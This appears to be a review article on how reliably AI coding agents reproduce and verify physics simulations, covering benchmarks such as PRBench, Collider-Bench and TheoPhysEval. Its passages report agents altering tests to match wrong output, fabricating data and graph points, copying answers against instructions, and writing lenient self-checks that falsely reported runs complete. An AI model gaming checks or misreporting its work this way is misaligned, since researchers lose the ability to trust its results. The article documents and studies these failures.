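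|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41% of those that ran) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The 68% for GPT-6 Sol is the share of its 143 runnable inputs that had at least one confirmed mismatch with the expert's file. These mismatched inputs account for 44% of all 220 requests. Another 17% ran and passed every check, 4% ran but had only unresolved checks, and 35% did not run.

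"Ran" here includes inputs that started solving before their first error and inputs that reported no error within two seconds. This loose standard probably doesn't explain the high error rates, because the first three models had mismatches in 39–56% of the inputs that ran to completion.

The 68% is also not the error rate of a modern agent, because Song and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off and had each model write its file in one attempt without running it. The choice of model matters a lot too, since GPT-6.1 Terra had less than half GPT-6 Sol's error rate under the same conditions. The finding that a successful run is weak evidence of correct physics should still carry over to agents.

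Most of the mismatches changed the answer. On a subset of 98 requests, Song and colleagues solved the equations and compared the results with the expert's. Of 63 comparable outputs with a mismatch, 56 were off by more than 1%, and the typical error was larger than the solution. One of the 63 was a false alarm, because the model had rewritten the problem in an equivalent form that the verifier didn't recognise. Only 6 of the 48 outputs that passed every check were off by more than 1%.

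The expert files had errors too. In 34 of the 220, a reaction term had the wrong sign, because a positive coefficient in MOOSE means the reaction consumes the substance. Song and colleagues corrected these before calculating the results above. Without the correction, a model that used the right sign would have scored lower than one that repeated the expert's mistake.

Two outputs passed every check but differed from the expert's solution by about 100%. The substance in these problems reacts within a layer about 0.3 mm thick, and both the model and the expert used meshes far too coarse to show it. All the files contained the right equation, but none of the solutions was reliable, and the verifier could not detect this because it does not check the mesh.

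### Repairs that make correct code wrong

Outside a benchmark, the verifier usually has no expert file to compare the input with. The model can instead write down its understanding of the request, and the verifier can check the input against that. Song and colleagues tested whether the verifier's report helps the model repair its input more than simply telling it to check its own work.

The verifier's report helped GPT-6 Sol but made GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna worse. For example, a model might misread a diffusivity of 0.1 as 0.01 in its summary but write 0.1 in the input file. The verifier correctly reports the mismatch, and the model then changes the correct value in the file to 0.01. This pattern accounted for 28 of the 35 cases in which the report lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score. The simple instruction never caused this error for that model.

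To confirm the cause, the researchers corrected the mistakes in the models' summaries in three steps. The report became more useful at each step for all three models it had harmed, and by the end it was better than the simple instruction. When the researchers supplied the expert's specification instead, the report helped all four models they tested.

With GPT-5.4, 143 inputs ran after repairs based on the report and 138 ran after the simple instruction, but the first group had worse physics. Checking only whether the simulation ran would have missed this harm. A person should therefore check the model's summary before the model writes or repairs any code. The summary is a short list of terms, coefficients and boundary conditions, so checking it should take much less time than checking the code.

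### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent can run and test its code, which should catch some of these mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) measured how much this helps on 17 finite-element tasks, such as calculating how a metal bar deforms permanently or how a solid block vibrates. A model had to write a Python function, and the benchmark compared the function's output with a reference program's on fixed inputs. The study extends an earlier benchmark, *FEM-Bench* (2025).

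Fifteen models tried each task five times, each time in a single response without running code. Their success rates ranged from 32.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 87.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Six of the models also worked as agents, both in SimpleAgent, which can only run Python code and submit an answer, and in OpenHands, a general coding agent with many more tools.

| Model | Single response | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
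|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |

Running code usually helped, though some OpenHands agents used up their budget before submitting anything, which is at least an obvious failure. The agents made 1,020 attempts and submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. The error rate was about 12% for Claude Opus 5 and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In all 249 cases, the agent had done some checking of its own.

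Repeating the task doesn't solve the problem unless someone can recognise the right answer. With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 77.1% chance of getting all three right.

Hamdi and colleagues had three language models classify the faults in the agents' testing, allowing more than one fault per case. A fourth model settled disagreements, which arose in 145 of the 249 cases, so the counts are approximate.

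In 73% of cases, the tests covered too few situations. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a cube lined up with the axes, and the program then failed on a distorted mesh. Many mistakes don't affect the results for an aligned cube. For example, the matrix that describes an element's shape is diagonal for such a cube, so swapping its rows and columns by mistake doesn't change the answer.

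In 70% of cases, the agent relied on checking general properties that many wrong programs also have. One common check is whether the stiffness matrix, which relates forces to displacements, is symmetric. If a program mistakenly doubles the whole matrix, the matrix stays symmetric, but every displacement is half what it should be. The original FEM-Bench paper lists symmetry and equilibrium among the field's standard checks. These catch some errors, but a program can pass both and still give wrong numbers.

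In 28.5% of cases, the test contained the same error as the code. For example, Kimi K3 misunderstood a material parameter and used the wrong meaning in both its program and the test's expected results, so the test passed. In another 12%, the agent explained away a failed test or changed it. On one task, Kimi K3 calculated the correct stress for its test, then replaced it with a value that matched its program's wrong output.

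These results led Hamdi and colleagues to try separate agents for coding and testing. The tester worked from the task description and could run the program but not read its source code. The success rate was 92.9% when GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, and 88.2% when they swapped roles. Each model had scored lower when working alone and giving a single response, but the study did not test either model working alone with the ability to run code. Some of the improvement may therefore come from running code rather than from having a separate tester.

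In one example, Fable's first program for a stretchy material matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to about $10^{-11}$. Astra, the second agent, then tested it by moving every point on the boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved by that amount too, but it didn't, and Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative. Even so, the testers approved 16 wrong programs in the 170 attempts across both arrangements.

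### Manufactured solutions and convergence tests

Analysts often check a simulation with a mesh study, repeating the calculation on finer grids until the answer settles. This estimates the error from the grid, but it doesn't show whether the program solves the right equation, because the answer to a wrong equation settles too.

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) demonstrated this with a correct program that calculates the electrical impedance of an electrode touching heart muscle, which should be 93.95 ohms. Dovelos put five one-line mistakes into the program, one at a time, and all five faulty versions passed a mesh study. One version treated the top boundary as insulated instead of grounded and gave 94.16 ohms, an error of 0.2%. Another swapped the conductivities of blood and muscle and gave 136.7 ohms. A program written by Qwen 3.8, a small open model, also passed,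 although it never solved the equation and its answer was about 1.5 million times too small.

The method of manufactured solutions is a better test because the analyst knows the exact answer in advance. The analyst chooses a solution, substitutes it into the intended equation, and works out the source term that would produce it. The program then has to recover the chosen solution from that source term.

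Suppose a substance diffuses along a line and also decays, with zero concentration at both ends:

$$-u''+5u=s$$

If the chosen solution is $u=\sin\pi x$, then $u''=-\pi^2\sin\pi x$, so the source must be $s=(\pi^2+5)\sin\pi x$. The program should return a value close to 1 at the midpoint. The table compares a correct program with one that leaves out the decay term $5u$. Both use a standard method whose error should fall by a factor of four each time the grid spacing halves.

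| Grid spacing | Correct program | Its error | Program without decay | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0055 | 0.0055 | 1.5191 | 0.5191 |
| 0.05 | 1.0014 | 0.0014 | 1.5097 | 0.5097 |
| 0.025 | 1.0003 | 0.0003 | 1.5074 | 0.5074 |

The faulty program looks fine in a mesh study. Its answer changes by 0.0094 and then by 0.0023, a decrease by the expected factor of four. Only comparison with the known solution shows that its error stays near 0.51.

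The rate at which the error falls is also informative. If the error is $E_1$ at grid spacing $h_1$ and $E_2$ at $h_2$, the observed order of convergence is

$$p=\frac{\ln(E_1/E_2)}{\ln(h_1/h_2)}$$

Here $p$ is about 2 for the correct program, as expected, and close to 0 for the faulty one. A subtler mistake, such as a crude approximation at one boundary, might reduce $p$ from 2 to 1, even though the error would still shrink towards zero. *PDE-SHARP* (2025) reports that most of the solvers it generated with language models reached only first order. First-order convergence is normal for some methods and a sign of a bug in others, so the analyst has to know what order to expect.

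Salari and Knupp, in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, state that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. But the chosen solution has to exercise every term. If the analyst tests a diffusion program with a straight line, $u''$ is zero everywhere, so a wrong diffusion coefficient has no effect.

Someone also has to derive the source term independently of the code. Agents can now derive it themselves, as *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes. But an agent that left the decay term out of its code may also leave it out when deriving the source. It would then use $s=\pi^2\sin\pi x$, and its faulty program would pass with second-order convergence. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) avoids this risk because the evaluator hides the manufactured solution from the agent.

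Finally, the method tests the code on an invented problem and may miss mistakes in the setup of the real one. For example, the test often replaces the real boundary values, so it could fail to catch a boundary that was wrongly left ungrounded.

Dovelos checks each answer directly, which requires a voltage field that matches the specified voltages and a current that conserves charge. The true voltage field dissipates the least power for a given voltage, so any other valid field gives an impedance that is too low. By a similar argument, any valid current other than the true one gives an impedance that is too high, so the true impedance must lie between the two. For the program with swapped conductivities, the limits were 88.62 and 93.98 ohms, so its answer of 136.7 ohms had to be wrong. The checker also rejected the program with the insulated boundary because the voltage there wasn't zero.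 Dovelos has tested this on only one type of problem, which is steady and linear.

### An omission copied from a source paper

All these checks need a correct statement of the problem, and a published paper may not provide one. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe such a case from Idaho National Laboratory. They used coding agents to add two test cases to TMAP8, a MOOSE-based program that simulates how tritium moves through the materials of a fusion reactor.

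For the first case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to implement a published model of tritium escaping from a ceramic as it heats up. Radiation leaves defects in the ceramic, and these trap tritium. The concentration of trapped tritium, $C_T$, should follow

$$\frac{\partial C_T}{\partial t}=\text{(trapping)}-\alpha_r C_T-k\,C_T$$

The term $\alpha_rC_T$ describes tritium that escapes from a defect, and $kC_T$ describes tritium that the ceramic releases when the defect heals. The source paper left out $kC_T$, or at least did not state it clearly, and the agent left it out too, so the simulation overestimated the trapped tritium. The automated checks alone did not identify the error, and people found it through critical review and extensive testing.

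Comparing the simulation with the experiment might not have revealed the omission. With the published parameters, $k$ is only about 0.4% of $\alpha_r$ at 650 K, just below the main release peak, so the missing term would barely change the curve there. A more direct test would be to switch off ordinary trapping and escape and let all the defects heal. All the trapped tritium should then be released, but in the agent's version it would stay trapped.

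The agent copied the paper's equation faithfully and so carried an expert's mistake into new code. To find the mistake, someone had to ask what happens to the tritium when a defect disappears. The MOOSE verifier would have passed the agent's input if the paper's equation had served as the specification. A manufactured solution derived from the same equation would have converged, and a second agent working from the same paper could easily have made the same omission.

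The second case involved deuterium, another form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten with a thin oxide layer. Bhave and colleagues asked an agent using GPT-5.4 to read the experimental measurements off a published graph. It ignored some data points and made up others, without expressing any doubt, and a person eventually had to read the graph by hand. Invented measurements are particularly harmful because the simulation is checked against them, so they can make a correct simulation look wrong or a wrong one look right. Plotting the extracted points over the original graph would be a quick way to catch this.

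The agents still saved a lot of time. Bhave and colleagues estimate that one case took about six hours with an agent, while a comparable case used to take an experienced developer four to five days. They describe this as an illustration, not a controlled comparison.

In the tungsten case, the developer and the agent had no published model to follow, so they built one and assumed that deuterium diffuses through the oxide as fast as through tungsten. A program could implement that assumption perfectly and pass every test in this section even if the assumption is false. The model reproduces the main trends for oxide layers up to 15 nm thick, but some peaks have the wrong shape or size. The original experiment also measured layers up to 100 nm thick, where the assumption should matter more. Predicting those results without refitting the model would be a better test of the physics.

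## How often agents reproduce published physics

A single case, such as the tritium model with its missing term, shows that an error can happen but not how often. Estimating a rate requires giving agents many tasks with known answers and grading every result. Two groups did this in the spring of 2026, and in both tests the agents usually got the numbers wrong. Agents did much better in later tests on self-contained physics problems, partly because the models were newer and the tasks were different.

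### PRBench: 30 papers in 11 fields

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the numerical results of 30 published papers in fields that include lattice QCD, plasma physics and quantum optics. More than 20 research groups at Peking University contributed the papers, and experts had already reproduced each paper's results. The agent received the paper and a task description, and wrote all the code from scratch without access to the experts' files.

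Another AI agent graded the work against the experts' code and numbers. Accurate data counted for 60% of the score, correct code for 30%, and understanding the method and handing in all the files for 5% each. Each agent tried every task three times. A run counted as a full reproduction only if it scored above 90% on all four parts.

| Agent | Method | Code | Data | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
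| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 78% | 43% | 21% | 92% | 34% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 36% | 16% | 90% | 29% |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.5 | 62% | 22% | 11% | 81% | 21% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V3.2 | 63% | 19% | 9% | 84% | 19% |
| OpenCode with Minimax 2.7 | 56% | 16% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5 | 51% | 19% | 11% | 67% | 18% |

No agent fully reproduced any of the papers. Even the best overall score overstates how well the agent reproduced the results, since 8.5 of its 34 points came from describing the method and submitting the files. A supervisor who read the agent's summary and found nothing missing would have had little reason to suspect that most of the data were wrong.

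Many of the errors were silent. In a task on atoms ionised by strong laser light, the agent described the equations correctly but reversed a condition in the code, which removed the main routes to ionisation. In a lattice QCD task, an older paper used $k$ for the string tension, which describes the force between quarks. The agent took it to mean the hopping parameter, which modern lattice programs use to set the quark mass.

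In a nuclear physics task, the agent replaced the paper's method with a simpler one. The paper's method calculates the forces on each proton and neutron from the arrangement of all the others, and repeats this until the results stop changing, while the agent used a fixed force. The agent got the total binding energies and nuclear radii roughly right, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6–14 MeV, when the allowed error was 0.5 MeV. Anyone who checked only the binding energies and radii would probably have accepted the result.

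Some agents made up data, although the instructions forbade it. One task used the density matrix renormalisation group, a method for finding the lowest-energy states of a chain of quantum particles. The method first builds up the chain and then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the answer. In the agent's program, the function for the sweeps only repeated the first stage. The scripts that produced the figures did not use the simulation's output and instead drew exponential curves with constants typed in by hand. Some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

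Qiu and colleagues describe a common way agents make up data. The agent writes a plausible simulation, runs into a crash or a slow calculation, and then fills the output files from a simple formula instead of finding the cause. The files look complete, so a reviewer has to trace the numbers back through the code to detect the problem.

### Collider-Bench: rebuilding searches for new particles

When the CMS collaboration searches for a hypothetical particle, it publishes how many events that particle should have added to the data. Outside physicists often rebuild such a search to test other theories. Before trusting their version, they check that it reproduces the published counts. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this step, with 10 tasks from four CMS searches for supersymmetry. Moreno and colleagues write that this benchmark provides the controlled evaluation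 that their own single runs with JFC do not.

The agent has to simulate the collisions and the detector, apply the paper's selection rules, and predict the number of events in each bin of a histogram:

$$y_k\approx L\,\sigma\,\beta\,\varepsilon_k$$

Here $L$ measures the size of the data set, $\sigma$ is the rate at which collisions produce the particle, $\beta$ is the fraction that decay in the required way, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the fraction of simulated events that pass the selection and land in bin $k$. For example, if $L=35.9$, $\sigma=10$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon_k=0.1$ in matching units, the bin should have about 18 events. An agent that leaves out $\beta$ gets about 36, and because the error doubles the count in every bin, the histogram keeps its shape.

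The score compares the predicted counts $\hat y_k$ with the published ones $y_k^*$:

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k(\hat y_k-y_k^*)^2}{\sum_k (y_k^*)^2}}$$

A histogram that matches perfectly scores 0, while one that is empty or has twice the correct count in every bin scores 1. Faroughy and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.33, the worst score of a physicist who did the same tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as an assistant. The agents worked alone for up to two and a half hours and usually tried each task three times.

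The table shows the number of tasks on which each model's average error was below 0.33. The last column compares only the shapes of the two histograms, after rescaling them to the same total.

| Model | Event counts, out of 10 tasks | Shape only, out of 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 4 |
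| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

No agent reliably matched the physicist. Most of the gap between the two columns comes from errors in the overall scale. On one task, Opus 4.7 had a shape error of 0.04 but a full error of 11.3, so its event counts were on average about twelve times too high. Agents used the production rate for the wrong process or mass, mixed conventions, or calculated the right rate but didn't apply it to the histogram. Scaling the plot to unit area, as many physics plots are, would hide all of these mistakes.

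The comparison with the physicist is not entirely fair, because the supervised workflow included comparing the final counts with the published ones, while the agents never saw their score. The physicist then judged whether a difference came from the detector model or from a mistake in the code. Some of the physicist's advantage may therefore come from this feedback rather than from better judgement. A fairer baseline would be a physicist who submits an answer without seeing the published counts.

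The time limit also affected some runs. In one, Opus 4.7 noticed that the simulated detector was recording an invisible particle as visible and corrected the code. The new simulation didn't finish in time, so the submitted numbers came from the faulty version.

The published counts were available online, and the agents could search the database that stores such results, though their instructions told them not to copy from it. Another language model checked the files and part of the log from 364 runs, including runs on an easier version of the tasks. It judged that 6% had made-up or copied results and another 6% had no valid result. Most of the fabrication came from Haiku 4.5, and almost none came from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. This suggests that better models fabricate less, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still had difficulty getting the overall scale right.

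### A Bell test with the method fixed in advance

A reproduction is more convincing if nobody can adjust the method after seeing how well the result matches. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to meeting this condition than most studies. (The group is separate from the one that built LQCDMaster.) Its agent, which used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, rebuilt a published simulation study for the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC), a proposed machine in China.

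In the simulated collisions, a Higgs boson decays to two Z bosons, each of which decays to two muons. The muons' directions determine a number called $I_3$, which cannot exceed 2 unless the spins of the two Z bosons are entangled. The original study gave four values of $I_3$, each for a different minimum mass of the lighter Z.

| Minimum mass (GeV) | Published | Agent | Difference | Agent, before detector effects |
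|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.823 | 2.774 | −1.7% | 2.691 |
| 10 | 2.913 | 2.873 | −1.4% | 2.776 |
| 20 | 3.092 | 3.033 | −1.9% | 2.932 |
| 30 | 3.048 | 3.090 | +1.4% | 2.921 |

All four values match the published ones to within 2%, which is about one statistical standard deviation. But each selection contains the next one, so the four tests are far from independent. The match is also a weak test of the detector simulation, because leaving the detector out entirely would still have given values within about 5% of the published ones. Muon isolation, which rejects muons with too much other activity nearby, had the largest effect of any detector step. Judging by its measured effect, omitting it would have put the results only about 2–4% off.

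The procedure is stronger evidence than the match. The researchers fixed the definitions, selections, random seeds and statistical method before evaluating the main sample of 200,000 events. Unchanging scripts then calculated the results from files whose checksums would reveal any alteration. The agent could test ideas in separate branches but needed a person's permission to change the main analysis. Nobody adjusted the analysis after the formal comparison.

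This separation prevented at least one false finding. In an early sample of 1,000 events, isolation seemed to change $I_3$ by 0.66. With the final definitions, the same sample gave 0.24 ± 0.27, and the full sample gave 0.043 ± 0.019, about one-fifteenth of the first estimate.

The agent and the researchers also found and dealt with several other problems:

- The detector settings used syntax that the installed program couldn't read. The agent translated the syntax and compared the results on identical events, without changing the physics.
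- One program recorded the muons as massless and the next gave them their real mass. The adjustment shifted the mass of some muon pairs by up to 0.45 GeV, so the analysis kept the original values as its reference.
- The agent wanted to test whether muons failed isolation because they were close to jets. In 37.5% of cases the nearest jet was at a distance of exactly zero, because the list of jets included the muon itself. The agent switched to the distance from the original quarks.

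Gao and colleagues told the agent not to tune its analysis to the published numbers, but they did not enforce this. The agent's first task was to read the local copy of the paper and its source files, which presumably contained the answers. They acknowledge this and do not call the study blind. Deleting the results from the agent's copy and blocking its internet access would have been a simple improvement, although the model might already have memorized the results. The study is also a single supervised case, so it gives no success rate.

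### Errors in the answer key

Every rate so far depends on the reference answers being right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a Yale-led team, checked this for six popular sets of physics questions. Physicists who worked in the relevant subfields first examined 250 questions from four of the sets to find out why the automatic grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol.

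They found that the model had made a physics error in only 12 of the 250 cases. In 143 cases the question or its reference answer was faulty, and in the remaining 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight $P$. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt6)$ and the reference was $\sqrt6P/18$. These are equal, but the grader compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit.

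Expert-written questions had problems too. According to the research group Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions created CritPt, one of the other two sets. The Yale team found faults in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges it checked. One, about the energy of a magnetic material, did not specify which of two standard definitions of spin to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Across all six sets, the experts attributed 19 of 308 problem cases to the model.

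The 250 cases left out questions that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so its overall error rate was higher than the 5% these counts suggest. After the corrections, its success rate on a single attempt was 79% for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 87% for a set on condensed matter and 87.5% for CritPt. It got at least one of four attempts right on 91%, 98% and 94% of the questions, respectively. The single-attempt rate is the relevant one for a user who doesn't already know the answer.

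Some of the remaining errors would be easy to miss in a research calculation. In one problem, three of four attempts copied a minus sign from a paper on a related but different quantity, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong sign. In another, all four attempts found the right three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves.

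*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports reasoning errors in 24 of 154 model solutions that had correct final answers. It also reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

### Fifty unpublished problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru who helped to lead the project, wanted a test that models could not pass by remembering published answers. A leading expert would typically need up to a day for each problem. One problem adapts a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

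The agents tried each problem once with web access and once without it.

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra initially solved nearly 90% of the problems. When the researchers showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the experts had made the mistakes. The experts checked, agreed and corrected their solutions, which raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50. The average cost was less than $3 per problem. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted that he had written one of the wrong answers.

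About five of the roughly six disagreements between Astra and the answer key turned out to be errors in the key. When a strong model and an expert disagree on a problem like these, the model may be right. Likewise, when an agent fails to reproduce a published result, the published result may be wrong.

The final score may still be slightly too high. The experts re-examined answers that differed from Astra's, so they could have missed errors they shared with Astra, a problem similar to the stopping bias that Klein and Roodman describe. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely and could have leaked some answers. To check for shared errors, a second expert could solve a random sample of the problems on which Astra and the key agreed. Even so, a few such errors would hardly change the conclusion that Astra is very good at this kind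 of problem.

Access to the literature didn't always help. On one problem, Opus 5.5 used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of the ones in the question, a mistake it did not make offline. Gemini and GLM copied the five-dimensional formulas into the four-dimensional black-hole problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had made a similar mistake when it reused the thrust formulas for the C-parameter.

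### Why a long analysis is harder

A posed problem comes with a precise question and one answer. In a collider analysis or a lattice calculation, the agent also has to choose inputs, interpret incomplete instructions and keep dozens of steps consistent. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it completes 20 independent steps correctly only 67% of the time, and 50 steps only 36% of the time. Real agents catch some mistakes, but an early one can invalidate everything that follows. In a group of linked problems in TheoPhysEval, GLM made a sign error near the start and carried it through the rest. That error was the main reason it scored lower with web access than without.

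Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 unpublished problems, but its scores varied widely when Novák and colleagues had it repeat the same Higgs analysis. PRBench and Collider-Bench tested older models, so their low success rates probably understate what current agents can do. But the varying Higgs scores suggest that newer models can still be unreliable on long tasks.

Agents do even worse when nobody has defined the problem for them. Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and fully solved none of them. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) tested whether agents could discover altered laws of physics by running their own experiments. An agent succeeded only if it stated the laws correctly and supported them with evidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of cases, and the other 11 models never did. Claude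 Opus 5 also stated the right laws in 16.7% of cases, but a language-model judge found that none of its reports had adequate evidence for them.

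## Checking agent-written papers after they are finished

When an agent does new research, there is no known answer to check its result against. Reviewers have to decide whether to believe the finished paper, either by reading it or by also inspecting the agent's code and logs. Both take much less work than re-deriving the result. Several studies from 2026 show how much each kind of checking can find, although much of the evidence comes from outside physics.

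### 135 papers on open problems

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 computational papers, nearly all of them by scientists from US national laboratories. For each paper, one of its authors proposed a direction nobody had published on and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One task was to find where a theory of crossing laser beams in a plasma stops predicting the results of particle simulations. Another was to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, with no time limit.

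GPT-6 Astra then graded each of the 135 papers four times, with access to the code and logs. It found that 114 broke at least one integrity condition, such as the rule that every reported number must trace to a log. Only one paper was both honest and complete, and none met all the conditions the scientists set.

The grading was strict, since each paper had to meet about 18 integrity conditions and failed if it missed one. GPT-6 Astra's papers met 97.8% of their conditions, but only 11 of the 15 met them all. If the pass mark had been 90% of the conditions, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21. The judge was also the same model as the top-scoring contestant. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed twice as many as the original judge but ranked the three groups of developers in the same order.

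So the figure of 114 depends on the judge and the pass mark. The differences between agents depend less on those choices. Six of the nine agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, failed on all their papers even with the 90% pass mark.

### What a reader can find in the manuscript

Lee and colleagues sort the integrity defects by type. The last column of this table is an inference from their definitions.

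| Defect | Papers affected, out of 135 | What a reader needs to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 | Code |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | Output files |
| Paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 | Logs |
| Agent used held-out test data during development | 23 | Code or logs |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Often the paper alone |
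| Misreported baseline results | 15 | The original paper or output files |
| Typed-in results presented as computed | 2 | Code |

A careful reader who spotted every misleading comparison and misreported baseline from the text would expose at most 36 of the failing papers. The other 78 or more had only defects that can't be confirmed without the code, output files or logs, though a reader might suspect a problem if, for example, two tables disagreed.

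In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. That program took its list of experiments from the launch script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Neither a reader of the paper nor a reviewer who saw only the completion report could have known about the missing runs. When Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 submissions, they found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58.

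Human reviewers also miss many errors when they work from the text. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials that planted errors in manuscripts. In one, 203 reviewers caught an average of about three of the ten major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the other, 522 reviewers caught an average of 2.6 of nine errors. Most of the agents' defects would be even harder to catch this way because they were not in the manuscript.

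Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked some of the required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments or a separate log for each random seed. Without a dated plan, nobody can tell whether the agent chose its method before or after seeing the results.

Some groups want reviews to start from the code. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers, asks reviewers to check each manuscript against its code, logs and raw output. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that the journal run the code and show reviewers the resulting evidence before they read the authors' account. The authors could correct the code or reply to the evidence, but they could not rewrite the evidence.

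### Tracing a number to the right run

Searching the agent's files for a reported number does not reliably verify it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues manually examined 256 numbers from 18 papers in the same benchmark. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A simple search accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

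A lattice analysis could easily contain such an error. Say an agent fits a particle's mass at three grid spacings and gets 0.142, 0.139 and 0.137, then reports 0.137 for the coarsest grid when it came from a finer one. A search will find 0.137 among the fit results, but the extrapolation to zero spacing will be wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks the context. For each number in a paper, it finds matching values in the result files and scores how many words the file's labels share with the surrounding sentence or table cell. It then repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If $k$ decoys score at least as well as the real number, the program calculates

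$$p=\frac{1+k}{11}$$

and accepts the number only if $p$ is at most 0.1, which requires $k=0$. The shared words must also exceed a minimum score.

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched 0.87487 in an output file, labeled as the same entropy. No decoy matched as well, so the program accepted it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not accept it, and a person confirmed that the number came from the wrong source.

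When the program accepted a number, people agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But it accepted only about a quarter of the numbers. In the two samples, 57% and 72% of the numbers it did not accept were traceable, so treating them as fabricated would be wrong more often than right. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

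Even perfect tracing shows only where a number came from. A checker could have traced every free energy in Limmer and Chandler's water simulations to an output file, because the program produced those values. Comparing the paper with the code might have exposed the wrong velocities, but it would not have exposed the error in the tritium model, where the code and the published equation were missing the same term.

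### 936 agents reviewing each other's work

Agents can also review papers. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, a 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and provided the computers, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier (2026) summarises the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

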